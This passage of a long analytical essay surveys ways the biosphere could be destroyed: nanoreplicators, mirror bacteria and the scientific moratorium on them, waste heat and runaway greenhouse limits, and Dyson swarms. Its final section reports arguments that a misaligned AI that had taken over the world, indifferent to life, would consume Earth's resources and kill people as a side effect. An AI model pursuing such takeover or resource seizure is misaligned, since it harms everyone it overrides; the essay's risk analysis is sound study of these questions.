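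The machines could not easily consume rock either. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* explains that rock has almost no chemical energy left to release, so a machine would have to spend energy to take it apart. The composition of rock also varies widely from place to place, and a machine built for one mixture of elements might end up surrounded by almost pure silica.

Freitas allowed that machines might draw a little energy from the same sources as deep microbes. They would then presumably have to operate almost as slowly as the microbes do, and an invasion that would in theory take two hours at the surface could take many thousands of years below it. McCluskey's objection is weaker here because, although killing a microbe may need very little energy, the machines would still have to multiply in the rock or arrive from above in enormous numbers.

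Even if everything Drexler feared came true, the likely result would be the collapse of complex life, with microbes surviving underground. To cause total biosphere loss, the machines' builders would also have to send a different kind of machine to kill the deep microbes, and they would need a motive for doing so.

Whether life could then return to the surface would depend on how long the machines lasted. Those that fed on living matter would run out of food and eventually break down, leaving the ground free for microbes carried up from underground by spring water. Drexler's artificial plants would still have sunlight and could cover the land for as long as they kept copying themselves.

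## Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one. It would replicate itself using much the same chemistry as any other living cell, so the doubts about diamond machinery in warm, wet soil do not apply to it.

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they don't match however they are turned. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life on Earth builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Nobody knows why, and the opposite arrangement should work just as well. The two arrangements don't work together, because most of what happens in a cell depends on one molecule fitting another. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous,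 Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares the mismatch to the way "my left glove won't fit my right hand."

If every molecule in a bacterium were replaced by its mirror image, the parts would still fit together, so the bacterium should grow just like an ordinary one when alone in a flask with suitable food. Mirror bacteria could not evolve from existing life, because all of its molecules would have to reverse at once, so they could exist only if people made them.

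In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al.) said they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. The almost 300-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* sets out the analysis behind the warning.

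### Why natural defences might fail

An animal's immune system first has to notice an invader. It does this with receptors that fit molecules typical of microbes, and nearly all of those molecules are handed. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that mirror versions would be unlikely to set the receptors off. (Vaughn Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of it.)

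The second line of defence, which includes antibodies, is more flexible and could in principle recognise a mirror microbe. But it usually responds only after a signal from the first, and it relies on cells that cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

Some defences do not depend on handedness. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without a matching receptor, and they attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals that would damage a mirror cell too. How much this would help depends on how the defences are connected. If a defence needs three steps in a row, and each step works one time in ten, the defence works one time in a thousand. Three separate defences that each work one time in ten would together stop the infection 27% of the time. Real immune systems contain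 both arrangements, which is why Cooper and Sweere find the overall effect hard to model. They point to two disorders in which people are born with a single part of the immune system missing. Both cause severe infections from early in life and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. The comparison is imperfect, but a mirror infection would probably impair more of the immune system than either disorder does.

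Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium may be able to cause disease without the special mechanisms that bacteria normally need to attach to and invade a host. Most bacteria are harmless even when they get past the skin, because they lack these mechanisms. In a mirror bacterium the mechanisms would probably fail, for the same reason that the host's receptors would. However, ordinary bacteria constantly leak through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system has to clear them away. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium could kill its host simply by continuing to grow, even slowly. Biologists know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates, but it seems to have similar weaknesses.

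In nature, the most common cause of death among bacteria is infection by viruses called phages. Phages can reproduce only in cells that can read their genes, and a mirror cell could not. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them, and many of the poisons that bacteria use against each other would probably have no effect on them.

### Why release might be permanent

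High-security laboratories greatly reduce the chance of an escape but do not eliminate it. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, in which human activity exposed people to high-risk pathogens. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, so it would starve outside the laboratory. This might work well against accidents, but Adamala and colleagues think once such an organism existed, someone else could fairly easily make one without the safeguard.

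Most escaped mirror bacteria might die out, but more could arrive after each failure, and a single population that took hold might last permanently. If each arrival in a new place had a 1% chance of taking hold, 100 arrivals would give a 63% chance that at least one did.

Doctors might be able to treat some patients. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Cooper and Sweere expect at least two existing classes of antibiotic to work on mirror bacteria, although early computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would. Even an effective antibiotic normally relies on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria. Antibiotics could protect a hospital ward or a greenhouse, but nobody could treat all the world's soils and seas.

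Biologists might instead release mirror phages. These would reduce the numbers of mirror bacteria, but a predator that depends on one prey species declines when that prey becomes rare, so it seldom eliminates a large, well-mixed population. Cooper and Sweere compare removing the bacteria to removing ink from water. The bacteria would also spread and evolve into new strains in the meantime.

The case that mirror bacteria would persist is therefore stronger than the case for any particular death toll. If they established themselves in a few ponds and harmed nothing, they would probably still be there centuries later, but that would be irreversible only in the trivial sense that Sunstein complained about. The warning is serious because it involves both a lasting presence and repeated exposure of people, animals and plants.

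### Would mirror bacteria starve?

Much of the food in nature is handed too. A mirror bacterium would make poor use of ordinary sugars and amino acids, and the mirror versions that would suit it are rare. It would have to live largely on nutrients with no handedness, which ordinary bacteria also eat.

Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), built mathematical models of this competition. In one of the simplest, ordinary and mirror microbes compete for a single scarce nutrient, which returns to the water when cells die. A few mirror cells introduced into an established population will multiply if

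a_m / d_m > a_n / d_n

Here a is the rate at which a cell takes up the nutrient and d is its death rate, with m for mirror and n for natural. If both kinds died at the same rate, the mirror cells would disappear whenever they took up the nutrient more slowly. But suppose phages, predators and rival bacteria cause 80% of natural cells' deaths, and mirror cells escape all of these. Mirror cells then die at a fifth of the natural rate, and they spread as long as their uptake rate is more than a fifth of the natural one. If those enemies cause only 30% of deaths, mirror cells need more than 70% of the natural uptake rate, which they might well not reach.

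An early abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* concluded that the widespread establishment of mirror organisms was "highly unlikely". A later abstract dropped that sentence and said that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

*Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, July 2026), written by six contributors to the technical report, argues that the revised version still claims too much. It points out that mirror life fails mostly in models where handedness makes no difference to the death rate. When the models include a predator that attacks only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had treated this as a special case, for instance where predators limit the natural population unusually strongly. Agashe and colleagues reply that such enemies often cause most bacterial deaths in surface waters, living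 soils and the bodies of animals, so the special case covers many of the places people care about.

They also reject two supporting arguments. Evolution may have had no way to produce mirror life, so the failure to find any in nature does not show that it cannot survive here. Diverse ecosystems may resist invaders to some extent, but foreign species still invade tropical forests.

The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about quantities that biologists could partly estimate, such as how many bacteria die from each cause in each kind of environment. The reply seems right that a model cannot show mirror bacteria would fail if it leaves out their main advantage. It does not show that they would succeed, however, because handedness offers no protection against drying out, heat or cold, and nobody has measured how well a mirror cell would feed in real soil.

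Speakers at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 disagreed about the threat, and one said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Another noted that some substances cells make are harmful in their mirror-image form, so the natural versions might poison a mirror cell. Cooper and Sweere reply that, in the limited research so far, such harm has appeared only at concentrations not found in nature, though they want further study.

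The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that the next big task was to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to distinguish harmless cells from harmful ones occur in both mirror-image forms across different species, so the answer is less certain than it seems. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, says there is too little information to estimate the risk definitively (IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity?*).

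Researchers can study this uncertainty without building a mirror bacterium. They can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, or try to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. Growing on mirror nutrients should be about as hard for ordinary bacteria as growing on ordinary nutrients would be for mirror bacteria.

### Animals, plants and ordinary bacteria

The Scientist's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, goes well beyond the views reported in the article. David Relman of Stanford University, who also co-wrote the warning, spoke of fatal infections "potentially leading to widespread extinctions and major changes to habitats and food chains". According to Micah Hanks of The Debrief, the technical report likewise warns that mirror bacteria could wipe out vulnerable species, and that losing species on which many others depend could severely disrupt ecosystems.

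That would be an enormous harm, but a "substantial fraction" of species is less than most or all of them. Species would differ in how much they relied on the defences that failed, and in how often they were exposed to the bacteria. A fungus that people have spread around the world has driven dozens of frog species to extinction, while other frogs carry it with little harm. Mirror bacteria might harm a far wider range of species. The collapse of complex life would require nearly all animals, plants and fungi to be vulnerable, and the article in *Science* does not discuss fungi.

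Human extinction is also possible in the worst case, although Adamala and colleagues do not predict it. The RAND team thought that isolated communities could wait out a pandemic. Isolation would help less against a microbe that lived in the soil and water around them, because it would still be there after the last patient died. People could still filter water, grow food indoors and take whatever drugs worked. It is much harder to say whether a small population could keep this up for centuries than whether it could survive the first year.

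Ordinary bacteria would probably survive. Mirror bacteria could compete with them for food but would have no special means of infecting or eating them, and ordinary bacteria would be better at using most of the available food. Cooper and Sweere worry that mirror strains could displace some of the microbes that recycle nutrients, with severe effects on everything that depends on them, but this would fall far short of exterminating all microbes. To kill the microbes in the South African gold mine, mirror bacteria would have to get nearly three kilometres down, tolerate the heat, and outcompete a species adapted to living there.

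Another reason mirror bacteria could not cause total biosphere loss is that they would be alive themselves. Even if they somehow replaced every other organism, the Earth would still have a biosphere, and its genes would still carry information that people had copied from ordinary life. The mirror-life argument therefore cannot support Torres's claim about the obliteration of all life.

### What scientists and governments did next

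Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be banned and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted limits on making certain essential components, such as a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new restrictions on the smaller mirror molecules that chemists are developing as drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down.

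Many scientists accepted the main recommendation. At a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, held in the tradition of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror life. The British government's research funding agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

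When Ireland surveyed the response in February 2026, there was still no binding ban. Fady was disappointed, because he thought a rule against research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. Earlier stopping points are harder to agree on. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell, but others think one would make useful molecules easier to manufacture outside living cells. At the National Academies workshop, one participant suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while another thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

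RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026) argues that governments cannot manage the harms of this technology as they appear, which is their usual practice, because once a viable organism existed, the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly. Published model weights pose the same problem, but mirror bacteria would also reproduce on their own. RAND therefore regards prevention as the only reliable defence, and wants the United States to seek cooperation even from its rivals.

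### Does AI bring a mirror cell closer?

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al.) put it at ten to 30 years. Ireland attributes the same range to the technical report of 2024, so later writers may simply have repeated it. The later forecast therefore may not show that AI makes little difference, even though AI advanced a great deal in between.

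AI systems could help with design and planning, and with working out why an experiment failed, but they could not replace the experiments. Nobody has yet assembled a living bacterium from non-living parts, even an ordinary one, so there is no working example for a model to learn from. Adamala and colleagues want any attempt to require several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and this protection will weaken if AI makes some of them easier.

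AI might also help people to foresee such dangers. Kevin Esvelt, another author of the warning, ran a small experiment before its publication, described in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025). Biologists with graduate training predicted what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common gut bacterium. Their predictions were not significantly more accurate with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with web search. Only ten people used the model, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference, and today's models are far more capable. The experiment also did not test whether AI could help people create the danger.

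### A decision made before any accident

Some of the people who called for a halt had wanted to make mirror life themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. Adamala and colleagues say that their group included researchers who had long-term goals of making mirror bacteria, and that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first.

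Their change of mind is good evidence that they are sincere, since they gave up a project that might have made them well known, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. The project was at least ten years from success, so they gave up less than if the cell had been nearly finished.

Analysis changed their minds, without any accident or near miss. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early enthusiasts, including the geneticist George Church in the book *Regenesis*, had expected mirror life to be safe because it would hardly interact with other life. They thought industry could use it without fear of infection or contamination. Church later signed the warning, after an analysis that started from the same fact reached the opposite conclusion, because organisms that cannot infect or digest mirror life also cannot control it.

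The case for waiting is unusually strong for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues think waiting would sacrifice few benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. Experiments on those molecules can also safely provide information, as the survey does in the invented valley. Deciding whether to wait is harder with AI, because its expected benefits are much larger and safe experiments may reveal less.

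Biologists have no calculation for mirror bacteria comparable to the one at Los Alamos. Agashe and colleagues can say which conditions would allow an invasion, but not how likely one is. The researchers judged they did not need a probability, because the possible harm was vast and permanent and the benefits were small.

In 1992 a group of scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", and urged anyone hoping to make them to consider this first. A thorough analysis followed only 32 years later. Funders paid for work towards mirror cells in the meantime, and the delay did no harm only because the cells proved so hard to make.

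## Waste heat and the capture of sunlight

Machines that heated the whole planet or blocked its sunlight could kill organisms without reaching them, unlike grey goo or mirror bacteria. The machines could do either while pursuing aims that had nothing to do with living things.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe how the heating might happen. At first AI saves energy, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. But AI systems running industry without people could keep expanding factories and power stations until these gave off more heat than the Earth can safely lose. Zhu and Zhu draw this limit on a graph without calculating where it lies, though the calculation is fairly simple.

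### Why all energy ends as heat

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat within moments. By the time a car has parked, nearly all the energy in the fuel it burned has warmed the engine, the brakes, the road or the air. This is waste heat, and the second law of thermodynamics makes it impossible to avoid entirely. A more efficient machine does more work with each unit of energy, but that energy still ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) therefore treats all the energy a civilisation uses as heat released on its planet.

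Whether waste heat warms the planet depends on where the energy came from. The energy in coal, uranium and deuterium would stay stored if nobody used it, so a power station that releases it adds heat. Sunlight already warms a dark roof. A solar panel on that roof turns some of the sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat later and perhaps elsewhere, but the total heat hardly changes.

Solar panels add some heat when they absorb light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a perfectly black panel adds 30% as much heat as a fusion plant of the same power. That is probably too high for panels on the ground, because clouds account for much of the Earth's reflection. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, calculate that replacing all the land on Earth with ocean, which is darker, would add only 5 watts of heat per square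 metre.

Solar power on Earth would run out of land before its heat became a problem. If panels covered all the land and turned a quarter of the sunlight that reached them into electricity, they would supply roughly 300 times the energy people use today. They would replace the forests and crops long before the heat mattered, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the profitable solar panels. Satellites that collected sunlight in space and beamed it down would add new heat to the Earth, as fusion would.

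### From watts to degrees

The power that a planet radiates into space rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the rule behind Freitas's heat limit for grey goo. When the heat coming in matches the heat going out,

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the power of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun. A is the share of light that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, so it absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. Q is the waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin (15°C), so the warming is

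ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

People now release about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, which has almost no effect on the average temperature. If energy use grew to about 60 times its present level, waste heat would reach 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of absorbed sunlight, and the formula gives a rise of 0.7°C. The true warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and because melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The greenhouse gases that people have added already trap 2.7 watts per square metre, a little more than the waste heat in this example.

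At 1,000 times present energy use, Q is 40 watts per square metre and the formula gives a warming of about 11°C. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, each extra degree lets the planet shed more heat than the one before. But the formula assumes that a warmer surface can always radiate more to space, which eventually stops being true on a planet with oceans.

### The runaway greenhouse

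As the sea warms, more water evaporates, until the lower atmosphere holds so much vapour that heat from the surface can't escape directly and leaves only from a layer high in the atmosphere. Goldblatt and Watson explain that further warming adds vapour beneath this layer without heating the layer itself, so the planet radiates no more heat. If it still absorbs more than it radiates, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 kelvin (1,100°C), when it glows at shorter wavelengths that water vapour lets through. By then the oceans have evaporated. Venus probably went through this process.

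Goldblatt and Watson put the runaway greenhouse limit at around 300 watts per square metre, and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites later results of 276 and 293. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), which concerns planets heated internally by the pull of their stars, treats that heat as equivalent to absorbed starlight. Waste heat should count in the same way. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so waste heat from 1,000 times present energy use would bring the total to 280, at the lower end of these estimates.

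Carbon dioxide is much less likely to start a runaway, because it warms the surface without increasing the total heat the planet has to lose. Goldblatt and Watson think it could still cause a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate tens of degrees hotter than today's.

Real atmospheres vary more from place to place than those in the simplest models. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth-like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model and found that dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat out, while changes in the clouds make the warming worse. In the model, the runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. The Earth would absorb roughly 24 of those 34 extra watts. If waste heat has the same effect as absorbed sunlight, a runaway could start at about 600 times present energy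 use. This figure is rough because cloud behaviour in such a climate is poorly understood.

### How long growth could continue

Balbi and Lingam calculated how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use. They considered three warming thresholds. A rapid rise of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, 12°C could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals, and 42°C could trigger a moist greenhouse. They found that if energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet would stop being habitable less than 1,000 years after the growth began. On Earth, that growth began around 1800.

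The table counts from today instead. Its temperatures come from the simple formula, so feedbacks would bring them sooner.

| Threshold | Times present energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C (1% of absorbed sunlight) | 60 | 410 | 210 | 6 |
| 6°C | 500 | 620 | 310 | 9 |
| Runaway, from the model of Leconte and colleagues | 600 | 640 | 320 | 9 |
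| 12°C | 1,050 | 700 | 350 | 10 |

By the same formula, a rise of 42°C would take 4,300 times present use, but the runaway would have started well before that.

Efficiency makes little difference to these times. If machines produced a tenth of the expected heat, the thresholds would arrive 116 years later at 2% annual growth, and a little over three years later if energy use doubled every year.

The last column matters for AI because some researchers expect growth of that kind. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. These forecasts concern robots that do not yet exist, and energy use might grow more slowly than output.

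Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if the world's total energy use grew by 15% a year, as that of data centres recently has, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so applying its growth rate to all energy ignores the decades AI would need to outgrow all other energy uses. On the other hand, their estimate is too long in that it assumes the planet can keep radiating more heat right up to 100°C. At 15% growth, the 600-fold increase would take only about 43 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) also points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached 100°C.

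Fuel is a more serious obstacle. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the coal, oil, gas and uranium they count would last about a year at 1,000 times present use. Reactors that used uranium more efficiently would make the supply last longer, but growth on that scale would probably need fusion. The sea holds enough deuterium for about 25 million years at that rate, and fusing all of it would release tens of thousands of times the energy needed to bring the oceans to 100°C. But no power station runs on fusion yet, and deuterium alone is harder to fuse than the deuterium-tritium mixture most researchers work with.

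The machines would also have to keep working as the planet heated up. If they used 1,600 times as much energy as people do now, their heat and the absorbed sunlight together would exceed the limit in Leconte and colleagues' simplest case, 282 watts per square metre, by about 20. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 years to turn the oceans to steam. Faster growth would shorten the time, but only if factories and power stations could keep expanding in air hotter than boiling water. If they broke down, the extra heat would stop. Sunlight alone is below the limit, so the steam would probably condense again, as Goldblatt and Watson expect it would after a large asteroid impact.

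### Moving into space

Heat therefore makes the Earth's surface a poor place for very large amounts of computing. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman regards waste heat as the hardest of the Earth's limits for a machine economy to engineer around. He expects it to push industry off the planet, because computer chips have little need to be here and sunlight and minerals are more plentiful elsewhere. Machines on Earth could use about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts if they kept their heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight. The Sun emits about 300 billion times as much power.

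Cooling a computer in space is hard because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A gigawatt data centre at room temperature would need a radiator of about one square kilometre, radiating heat from both sides. Zhu and Zhu think building such structures would be a major engineering project. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* presents cooling as more manageable and launch prices as the main obstacle. Both problems look solvable for an industry hundreds of times larger than today's.

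This is a good argument that the oceans would not boil, because an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would gain so little by staying on Earth. It is a weaker argument that Earth would not become dangerously hot. An industry that doubled every year would go from 60 times present energy use to 1,000 times in about four years, and it might well do so while building the rockets and factories it needed to leave. If several AI systems or countries were competing, any that slowed down to protect the climate could fall behind.

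### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun is the largest source of energy in the solar system. A Dyson swarm, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, is a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm would catch nearly all the Sun's light.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how long it would take to dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They were studying why nobody has seen signs of aliens, rather than the Earth's fate. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build.

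Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to dig up rock and metal and throw it into space, where factories turn it into more collectors, which beam power back for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
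- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors;
- processing the material and putting it into orbit takes five years.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules. The collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. In five years (1.58 × 10⁸ seconds), each square metre of collector could therefore supply enough material for

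(9,000 × ⅓ × ⅒ × 1.58 × 10⁸) / (9 × 10⁶) × ½ / 3.92 ≈ 670 more

The complete swarm would have an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. If the robots started with one square kilometre and multiplied the area by 670 in each round, they would need about six rounds, or 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own model gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury's mass removed in the last four years.

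The 31 years begin once a fully automatic mine is running on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg thought self-copying machines and AI could plausibly become available over the next few millennia, so they were not predicting a swarm within 31 years of 2013.

They also left out most of the waste heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that if the Sun's entire output reached Mercury as heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and the machines would melt long before it got that hot. If lifting the material released as much heat on the ground as the energy used to lift it, and the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin, where rock begins to melt, dismantling the planet would take roughly 850 years.

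But a swarm need not use the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest the collectors would probably be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. The films alone would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If the struts brought the total to 1% of Mercury's mass, waste heat would make the work take at least about 14 years, rather than 850 for the whole planet. The heat objection is therefore strong against dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but much weaker against the claim that machines could block the Sun.

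### An Earth without sunlight

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would cut off the Earth's sunlight unless the builders left a gap, and they would lose very little by leaving one. Nearly all the loss of sunlight would come in the last few years of construction, so people would see almost no change for most of it. Blocking 1% of the light would cool the Earth by about 0.7°C before feedbacks, and blocking 10% would cool it by about 7°C.

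The Earth might stay warm even if the swarm blocked its sunlight. The swarm would have to get rid of all the energy it captured. If it radiated that energy as heat evenly in all directions from Mercury's distance, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared from collectors at about 360°C, which plants cannot use for photosynthesis. The Earth would freeze if the swarm sent its energy far out into the solar system before using it. The builders might have a reason to do this, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature.

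In either case photosynthesis would stop. Most plankton would die within weeks, trees would last longer on their reserves, and then the animals would starve. People with nuclear reactors and indoor farms might outlive the wild animals. Fungi and bacteria would have plenty of dead matter to eat for some years.

In the cold case, land far from the sea would freeze within weeks. The top hundred metres of the ocean would at first lose about one degree every three weeks, so much of the surface would take around a year to freeze. The ice would then slow the cooling of the water underneath. It would stop thickening when it let out heat only as fast as the Earth's interior supplied it, at a thickness of

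h ≈ kΔT/q ≈ (3 × 230) / 0.09 ≈ 8,000 metres

Here k is how well ice conducts heat, ΔT is the temperature difference between its top and bottom, and q is the heat from the interior in watts per square metre. The ocean is only about 3,700 metres deep on average, so most of it would freeze to the bottom, though this would take tens of thousands of years. Pockets of water might stay liquid around volcanic vents. The animals there need oxygen that photosynthesis once made, but some of the microbes live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and do not need sunlight.

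The surface would eventually cool to about −235°C, cold enough to freeze the air. Even then, because rock gets warmer with depth, there would be liquid water, but only below about nine kilometres. The layer where microbes live today would take several hundred thousand years to freeze. The microbes might survive by moving down as the deeper rock cooled, but that rock has fewer cracks, and nobody knows whether they could get through.

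The darkness could last that long even if the machines abandoned the swarm. Project Dyson (2026), a hobbyists' website, quotes a study in which Lacki expects that, without maintenance, collisions between collectors would destroy most large swarms "within a few million years".

### What each outcome would kill

Ranked by what they would kill, the end states come out in this order:

| End state | What would die | What might survive |
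|---|---|---|
| Hot Earth, 6 to 12°C warmer | Many species, with mammals gone from large regions | Many animals and plants, and nearly all kinds of microbe |
| Dark but warm Earth | Plants and nearly all animals | Microbes on land, in the sea and underground |
| Dark and frozen Earth | Nearly all complex life | Microbes near vents and deep in the rock |
| Boiled ocean | Everything on the surface and in the sea, and later the deep microbes | Nothing, if the heat lasts |
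| Dismantled planet | Everything | At most a few dormant microbes in the fragments |

Boiling the oceans would be worse than freezing them because it would leave no refuge for life. Rock deeper than about five kilometres is already too hot for life, so underground microbes could not survive heat spreading from the surface by living deeper. With the surface at 1,100°C, even the deepest microbes would be dead after roughly 35,000 years.

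Taking the Earth apart would need about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or about a week of the Sun's entire output. A complete swarm could supply that much energy, but waste heat would again limit the pace. On the same assumptions as for Mercury, the job would take about 15,000 years if the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin.

The physics behind the table is mostly well established, and the main uncertainty is the exact point at which a runaway would begin. Everything about the machines is assumed, including fusion on a huge scale, factories that copy themselves, and decades of growth without a breakdown. A hot Earth requires the fewest of these assumptions and could result from carelessness. An industry on Earth that heated the planet much further would probably destroy itself before it killed the microbes underground. A swarm would not have this limit, because its collectors would keep working however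 cold and dark the Earth became.

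## Would a superintelligence leave the Earth alone?

The builders of a Dyson swarm could preserve life on Earth by leaving a gap for sunlight, so its survival would depend on whether they wanted to. A misaligned AI that had taken over the world, and that nobody could stop, might preserve people, other life, both or neither.

The argument that a superintelligence would preserve neither assumes only that it is indifferent to them. It builds on Torres's point that resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the argument to the Earth and concludes that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all the sentient life that came from Earth. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he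 said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Soares's claim covers people and any animals that can feel, but not microbes, and those deep underground would be much harder to kill.

### The price of sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth's share of the Sun's output is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

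πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Yudkowsky compares this share to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Likewise, the small size of the share matters only if the AI wants to spare the Earth.

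Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault gives millions to charity, so it would be correct to expect him to spare something for the less fortunate. One also pointed out that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, and that many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one. Both objections show that humans often care a little about others, but not that an AI would, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that doesn't.

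To buy the sunlight instead, people would have to use it to make something that the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. David Ricardo's theory of trade does not guarantee that they could. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses, which people sent to slaughter after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

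If the AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ also assumes a gap that follows the Earth round its orbit. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so they would keep drifting into the gap. *Welfare biology and AI*, part of a series of posts about the suffering of wild animals, considers two solutions. The builders could give the collectors engines so that they could move aside, or they could leave a whole ring of the swarm open all year. A ring just wide enough for the Earth would take up

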